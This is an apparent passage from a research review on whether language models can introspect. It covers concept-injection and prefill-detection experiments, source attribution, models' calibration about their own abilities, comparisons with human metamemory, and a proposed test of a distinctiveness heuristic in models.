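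The researchers also tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could explicitly report that someone else had written the start of its reply. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and began its reply for it with "Haggis is". After the model answered, they asked it whether someone had supplied the opening. For five such topics, the probability that it correctly said yes was between 0.56 and 0.99.

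The researchers then changed what the model could retrieve from the user's request by replacing the stored information at those tokens with information from a request to describe haggis. The probability of reporting a prefill fell below 0.01 for four of the five topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. When the model had freely chosen its own food, giving it the stored information from the haggis request could cause the opposite error, making it say that someone had supplied its opening. This worked for all eight topics they tried, though not at every point in the reply.

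The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to compare its reply with the earlier information only when it has to report on that reply. This doesn't conflict with Lindsey's timing control, because that control changed the tokens of the later question, while the late replacement here still affected the tokens before the reply.

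G. and Lindsey interpret the stored information as the model's intention, but it also includes the request itself. A model that checked the reply against a request to describe haggis would accept "Haggis is" as a sensible opening, whether or not it had stored a plan to say it. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on comparing the reply with what came before, but it doesn't show whether the model consults a stored intention or works out again whether the reply fits the request.

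The model does not seem to use surprise when it reports whether a text is its own, although surprise affects how it continues the text. The researchers divided the effect of the replacement into a part that carries information about surprise and entropy and a part that does not. The first part alone left the model's verdict unchanged, and the second reproduced the whole effect.

### Detecting that something is wrong

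Lindsey also told models that researchers could inject "thoughts" into them and asked whether they detected one. With injections at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey counted only cases in which the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have relied on noticing the topic in its own reply.

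Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts in two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both could detect that a concept had been injected but usually could not name it.

| Model | Detected an injection (best layer) | Named the right concept (best layer) | False alarms without an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
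| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

"Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses, whatever concept the researchers had injected. Wrong guesses also came earlier in its replies than right ones. When the injection stopped before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but at many layers it mentioned the right concept much less. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without identifying its content. They name the right concept mainly because the continuing injection makes them more likely to mention it.

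A general tendency to say yes also explains some of the detections. At many layers, injection made Qwen as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself. Even at one of the better layers, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. But at that layer it reported an injection in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so the tendency to say yes explains only part of the result.

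Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found evidence that some of the content survives. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first exchange of a conversation and removed the injection before asking about it. By default, the probability that the model would answer "yes" hardly changed, from 0.2% without an injection to 0.3% with one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability rose from 0.8% without an injection to 39.9% with one.

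The researchers also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected, and read its probabilities from its last layers. These probabilities carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept with the document and 1.66 bits with the best prompt, out of a possible 3.17. The model could nearly always identify "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". The signal must therefore have carried some content.

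Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection may leave traces that make a concept more probable without the model recognising the concept as injected. The effect of the document was also unreliable. It helped Qwen2.5-72B reach 89% accuracy but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. In several of the main model's conditions, the injection changed answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, more than it changed answers about injection.

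A signal that something is wrong, without information about what, could be enough to make a model doubt an inserted reply, but the model could not learn from it what it was going to say. Such a signal also can't fully explain Lindsey's prefill result, which depended on whether the injected concept matched the inserted word. In the prefill experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 was most sensitive to injection at a different layer than in the other test, so the two tests probably involve different mechanisms.

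### Whether such reports need access to internal states

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection should require two things. To pass, the model must use information from its internal states that is not available in the text (privileged access). It must also represent those states, for example as "someone has altered my normal state", and not merely be affected by them (second-order computation).

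They found that one kind of test fails the first condition. In that test, researchers calculate a label for each sentence from a model's hidden states, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new sentences. A model could succeed without access to those states, since simple classifiers that saw only the numerical representations of the input words did as well as Llama 3.1 8B, or better. When the labels had no relation to the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than always choosing the most common label.

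The injection test meets the first condition because the text is the same with and without the injection. To test what the models were reporting, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they didn't change the hidden states but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could report only an injection or nothing unusual, they often reported an injection in these trials. When the models could also report manipulation through the prompt, they still failed to distinguish it from an injection.

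The models may therefore have been reporting that something was unusual, not that someone had changed their internal states. Singh and colleagues argue that detecting an injection is not enough to show introspection. Even a model that could tell the two kinds of manipulation apart might be responding to some side effect of the injection. They do not conclude that models lack introspection, and they could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

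The same conditions help in judging the evidence on prefills. The models in Wang and colleagues' tests could often have used style or formatting, so those results do not establish privileged access. Lindsey's prefill experiment gives better evidence of privileged access, because changing only the hidden states changed the model's answer. But the experiment does not meet the second condition. A model could disown "bread" because the word doesn't match an earlier hidden state, without representing that it had intended to say something else. That comparison could still stop the model from accepting an inserted word as its own.

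## Where the comparison with human memory fails

A person who doubts a memory can try to recall where they were and who was speaking. Reality monitoring and the distinctiveness heuristic both rely on such details. A language model can't check facts in its weights this way, because training adjusts the weights slightly with each batch of text and ordinarily leaves no record of where or when a fact appeared that the model could consult later. It can, however, check who said something in a conversation by looking back at the text.

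The difference matters less for general knowledge. Most people know that Paris is the capital of France without remembering how they learned it, so they couldn't check that fact by recalling the occasion either. A model's inability to recall learning a fact mainly distinguishes its memory from a person's memory for events, such as studying the word lists used in most of the human experiments.

### Teaching a model where a fact came from

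Developers could add the source to the training text. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried this with 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document combined facts about several people and had a label made from the first three letters of their surnames. The training had two stages:

1. The model read all the documents with their labels inserted, so that it could learn the facts and the labels together.
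2. It practised answering questions about some of the documents and giving the label after each answer.

The researchers then asked the model about the remaining documents, whose labels it had seen only in the first stage. For example, when asked where Lora Johnston works, the model should answer "Microsoft Teams" and add the document's label, "bro-goo-aus-joh".

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to cite its sources reasonably well without becoming much worse at predicting text. They had to repeat each document with its sentences in different orders. They also had to stop the model from attending to neighbouring documents during training, because otherwise it linked source labels to the wrong facts.

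The model learns a document's label as one more association and can get it wrong like any other fact, though the label does let someone else look up the document. The test was also easier than real use would be, because the surname in a question reveals part of the label and each fact came from only one document, whereas a real fact may appear in thousands. Even a correct citation wouldn't expose a common misconception, since the model could cite a real page that contains the same mistake.

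### A trace of when a model learned something

A model's weights may keep some trace of when it learned a fact, even if the training data doesn't label the time. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B on facts about famous people in six stages, with different people in each. They replaced the names with random strings or phrases so that the model couldn't use facts from earlier training. A probe of its hidden states could then distinguish people in the first stage from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people the probe had not been trained on. After more fine-tuning, the model could report the right stage about 80% of the time.

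This trace seems closer to familiarity than to recollection, and it does not record a date. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the data from an earlier stage at the end, the people in it moved to the "recent" end of the scale. Training longer on one stage also moved its people toward that end, while names the model had never seen were at the opposite end. However, differences in the model's confidence did not fully explain the scale. It also isn't purely a measure of recency, because after 30 further rounds of training on all the data mixed together, the probe was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

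All the facts about each person came from the same stage of training, so the experiment shows only that the model's hidden states reflect when it encountered a name. That would not help it detect a false link between two familiar names, such as Barack Obama and Chicago.

### Expecting to remember

Finding nothing in a search of memory is evidence only if the searcher would have expected to find something. *Inference about Absence as a Window into the Mental Self-Model* (Mazor, 2025) illustrates this with a shopper looking for durian, a strong-smelling fruit. The shopper smells nothing and suspects that the shop has none. Being able to smell a mandarin then makes the shopper more certain, because it shows that their sense of smell is working, even though it provides no information about the shop's stock.

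Mazor concludes that people can judge something to be absent only if they know they would have noticed it if it had been there. This knowledge comes from a self-model, a simplified representation of their own mind that lets them predict what they would see or remember in a new situation. They don't have to be able to put this knowledge into words.

Mazor's evidence from memory starts with the mirror effect, in which the things people easily recognise when they have studied them are also the things they easily reject when they have not. In one experiment, people who had memorised a list of names were especially confident in recognising their own name when it was on the list and in rejecting it when it was absent. Good memory for their own name explains the confident recognition. On Mazor's account, the confident rejection also requires people to know that they would have remembered their name.

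Experiments by Strack, Förster and Werth in 2005 provide stronger evidence because they changed what people believed, leading some to think that common words are easier to remember than rare ones and others to think the opposite. Each group then became more likely to call a word new if it was the kind they thought was easier to remember. In one experiment, the groups picked up these beliefs through practice, without being told them. One group practised recalling words, which is easier with common words, and the other practised recognising them, which is easier with rare ones.

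People can't always report the expectations they use to judge their memories. When asked, they tend to say common words are more memorable, even in conditions where they recognise and reject rare words more accurately. Asking a language model what it would remember might therefore miss an expectation that affects its answers.

### Rejecting something without a self-model

Mazor also considers explanations that don't need a self-model. The philosopher Anna Farennikova argues that people can perceive absence directly. Someone who returns to a café table sees at once that their laptop is gone, because the scene doesn't match what they expected. Mazor replies that a waiter blocking the view would also create a mismatch, but the person wouldn't conclude that the laptop was gone. So the expectation must include some knowledge of what the person can and can't see.

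Another explanation is that the brain compares a signal for presence with a signal for absence and chooses the stronger one. Mazor doubts this because it would require cells that respond to the absence of, for example, cats, and those cells would be active nearly all the time.

The objection that people can notice a missing memory only if they expect to remember something is weaker for language models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, seems to have features for unfamiliar names that are active by default. A model with such features could decline a question about an unknown person without that expectation. The features would be less useful for a false claim about a famous person, because the model would need a signal that it lacked that particular fact.

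People can correctly say that something is absent without first practising the task. In a visual search experiment that Mazor cites, people looking for a red dot quickly and correctly said it was absent on the very first trial when the search was easy. A language model, by contrast, may have had a great deal of practice during training, so its refusals could come from a learned threshold and not from an estimate of its own memory. The lag between what Fu and colleagues' models learned and what they judged they could answer fits this explanation, since a judgement based on current memory should have kept up.

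### Where a model could get its expectations

A model could learn from its training text which facts are famous and which are obscure. A fact's fame would be a useful guide, but it reflects what people tend to know or write about, not what this model has retained. Developers could provide better evidence by testing the model and training it on the results, as Park and colleagues did, but that evidence would go out of date as the model learned or forgot facts. A user could also describe the training data in the prompt, although the model would then be relying on the user's word.

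Some evidence suggests that models' expectations about themselves are unstable. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) asked four models to write science, technology, engineering and medical tasks they were confident they could do. The researchers then replaced technical terms, translated the instructions, and changed the numbers by about 15%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 classed 79% of the altered tasks as beyond their ability, compared with 58% for Mistral Large and 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

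Kale and Nadadur think the models based their confidence on memorised problems. But another model rewrote the tasks, and the researchers checked only a tenth of them by hand, so some may no longer make sense. The result is also weak evidence about memory in particular, because a model can recall the relevant facts and still be unable to do a task.

### Revising an estimate after trying

People can also learn about their abilities by noticing how a task went. At Carnegie Mellon University, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) compared people with four chatbots in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*. In one study, 164 people guessed what 20 hand-drawn sketches showed. They estimated their scores before and after, with no feedback in between. On average, they predicted 13.1 correct guesses, got 12.4, and afterwards estimated 12.9.

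ChatGPT, using GPT-4, predicted 13.2 correct guesses and got 12.5, but afterwards estimated that it had got 16.1. Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted 10.0, got only 0.9, and then estimated 14.4. Although Gemini greatly overestimated its total, its confidence in individual guesses still separated right from wrong fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.79 for people. Gemini's AUROC is based on only about 28 right guesses across 30 attempts at the task.

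Two further studies used trivia questions and questions about a university the researchers did not name. They added Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, and in some cases used newer versions of the other chatbots. The table shows how far, on average, estimates made before and after each task were from the true scores.

| | Sketches (20) | Trivia (22) | University questions (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.95 → 2.36 | 3.51 → 3.72 | 4.84 → 4.28 |
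| ChatGPT | 1.47 → 3.67 | 3.39 → 3.42 | 6.39 → 6.62 |
| Gemini | 9.10 → 13.47 | 4.94 → 6.65 | 1.57 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet | – | 2.15 → 1.44 | 1.08 → 1.50 |
| Claude Haiku | – | 2.50 → 2.07 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

The table doesn't support the claim in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's summary by Bittel, that only humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. Haiku's estimates improved in both studies it took part in, and Sonnet's improved in one. People's estimates clearly improved only with the sketches. Their improvement on the university questions could have been chance, and after the trivia they underestimated their scores.

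Cash and colleagues suggest that most of the chatbots failed to improve because they lack the experience of doing the task, such as noticing that an answer is hard to recall. That may explain some of the difference, but not why Haiku improved. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

### Newer models and repeated failure

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested newer models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They offered each model a series of nine programming jobs. The model could decline any job, but if it accepted, it gained a dollar for succeeding and lost a dollar for failing. They chose the jobs so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one, and they told it the result of every job it accepted.

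Some models became more cautious. By the fifth job, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers, the ideal rate, and its profits rose. It had mainly learned to accept fewer jobs, though, and was no better at telling which ones it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit. Every model still predicted success more than half the time, even after repeated failures.

In this task, the models were worse at monitoring than at decision-making. They overestimated their chances of success, but their choices were roughly rational given the chances they reported. The researchers had turned off the models' hidden reasoning to get predictions made in advance, so the results may not apply to models that reason before they decide.

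In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues allowed ten models to reason, gave them 499 long programming tasks, and asked them after each step to predict whether they would succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete and slowly on tasks they would fail, so their predictions separated successes from failures better at first and worse later. Several of these models improved again when they reviewed their submitted work.

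The programming experiments show that more experience with a task doesn't reliably make a model better at judging its chances of success. They had no human comparison, so they can't show that people would have done better.

### Predicting later memory

Psychologists also ask people to predict whether they will remember something they have just studied, a prediction called a judgement of learning. *Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory* (Huff and Ulakci, 2025) compared people's predictions with ratings from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

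The test used sentences that are easy to misread, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house." Each followed a sentence that either fit it ("Bill has chronic alcoholism") or did not ("Bill likes to play golf"). Seventy-eight people rated how memorable the second sentence in each pair was and later took a recognition test. Their ratings predicted which sentences they would recognise, but the models' ratings did not clearly predict this.

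Huff and Ulakci compared the models' ratings with what people remembered. They never tested the models' memory, so their result doesn't support Liu and colleagues' description of it as a failure of the models to predict their own future memory. The prompt also didn't specify whose memory the ratings referred to, whereas the people were predicting their own. Psychologists treat predictions about oneself and about others as separate judgements, a distinction that the review *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others* discusses.

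The study also doesn't clearly show that people's ratings predicted recognition better than GPT-4o's, because the confidence intervals overlap so much. When the sentences fit together, the slope relating ratings to recognition was 0.167 for people (95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.316) and 0.045 for GPT-4o (−0.159 to 0.248).

A direct test would have to let the model forget. Researchers could teach it new facts through fine-tuning, ask it to predict which ones it will still recall after training on something else, and then do that training and test its recall. If the facts stayed in its context, the model could look them up.

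### Whether the differences matter

One could object that these differences don't matter if a model's signals serve the same function as a person's. Human metamemory is also indirect. *The Self-Reference Effect in Metamemory and the Role of Beliefs* notes that people infer what they will remember from cues such as how common a word is and even font size. If people can't observe their own memories directly, it would be unfair to require a model to do so.

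*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes similarities that support this objection. Koriat proposed that people feel more certain when the possible answers that come to mind agree. Semantic entropy and similar checks apply much the same idea to a model's answers. People and models also tend to be overconfident, and training can improve the judgement of both.

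Steyvers and Peters also describe differences between people and models, and they don't claim that function is all that matters. Psychologists usually think human confidence involves one mental representation that evaluates another. Models may not form the evaluating representation unless they are prompted or designed to. When interpreting a speaker's uncertain statement, models are also more likely than people to confuse their own beliefs with the speaker's.

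Inference from cues can count as monitoring, and a signal that separates true answers from false ones helps someone decide what to trust, however it arises. But two systems that use different cues can do equally well on one test and still fail on different questions. A person might reject a false memory because it lacks the sound of a voice. A model needs other evidence, and if that evidence is only the strength of an association, the model will miss errors that a person could catch by noticing a missing detail. Also, when researchers sample a model's answers and compare them, the researchers are doing the checking, and the model may not do anything similar when it answers a user.

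### Testing for a distinctiveness heuristic

A model might still be able to use missing details as evidence about facts in its weights. Dodson and Schacter's 2002 experiment, in which expectation alone changed how many new words people rejected, suggests a way to test this:

1. Researchers invent several hundred facts about fictional people. They teach half as bare statements, such as "Mara Venn founded a school in Orlit". They surround the others with details, such as who opposed the school and what its building looked like. The main statements appear equally often in both halves.
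2. They check that the model can recall the main statements in both halves equally well, and that it can also recall the extra details.
3. They test it on true statements from the bare half, mixed with lures. A lure might pair Mara Venn with a town that belongs to someone else in the same half.
4. Before the test, they tell the model either that the statements could come from either half or that all the true ones come from the bare half. They use the same weights and the same questions in both cases.

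A model that used the heuristic should reject more lures when it expects some true statements to bring back details. Suppose it recalls details for 80% of detailed facts and seems to recall them for 5% of bare facts and lures, and half of the statements are true. If the true statements are drawn equally from detailed and bare facts, then by the formula for absence, finding no details should lower the probability that a statement is true from 50% to about 38%. If they are all drawn from bare facts, the probability should stay at 50%.

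The same weights would produce both sets of answers, so differences in what the model had stored couldn't explain the result.

The first instruction might simply make the model more cautious. Researchers could check this by adding a third instruction that encourages caution without mentioning details. They could also give the original instructions to a copy of the model that had learned every fact as a bare statement. If that copy changed its answers just as much, the effect would probably come from the wording of the instructions rather than from what the model had learned about its own memory.

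The strategy could fail because models tend to invent details. If a model produced a convincing description of the school for 80% of the lures too, missing details would no longer distinguish the lures from true statements. Researchers would therefore need to ask the model for details about the lures and record how often it supplied them.

Strack and colleagues' method suggests a way to run the test without instructions. Before the main test, the model could take a short quiz on either detailed or bare facts and see that its answers were correct. If the model rejected more lures after the detailed quiz than after the bare one, it would have formed an expectation from its own performance.

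The researchers could then train the model on other material until it lost most of the details but kept the main statements. If the model tracked what it could still remember, it should stop treating missing details as evidence against a statement. If it kept rejecting statements because details were missing, it would resemble the patients with Alzheimer's disease who still used the heuristic after their memories had become too poor for it to work.
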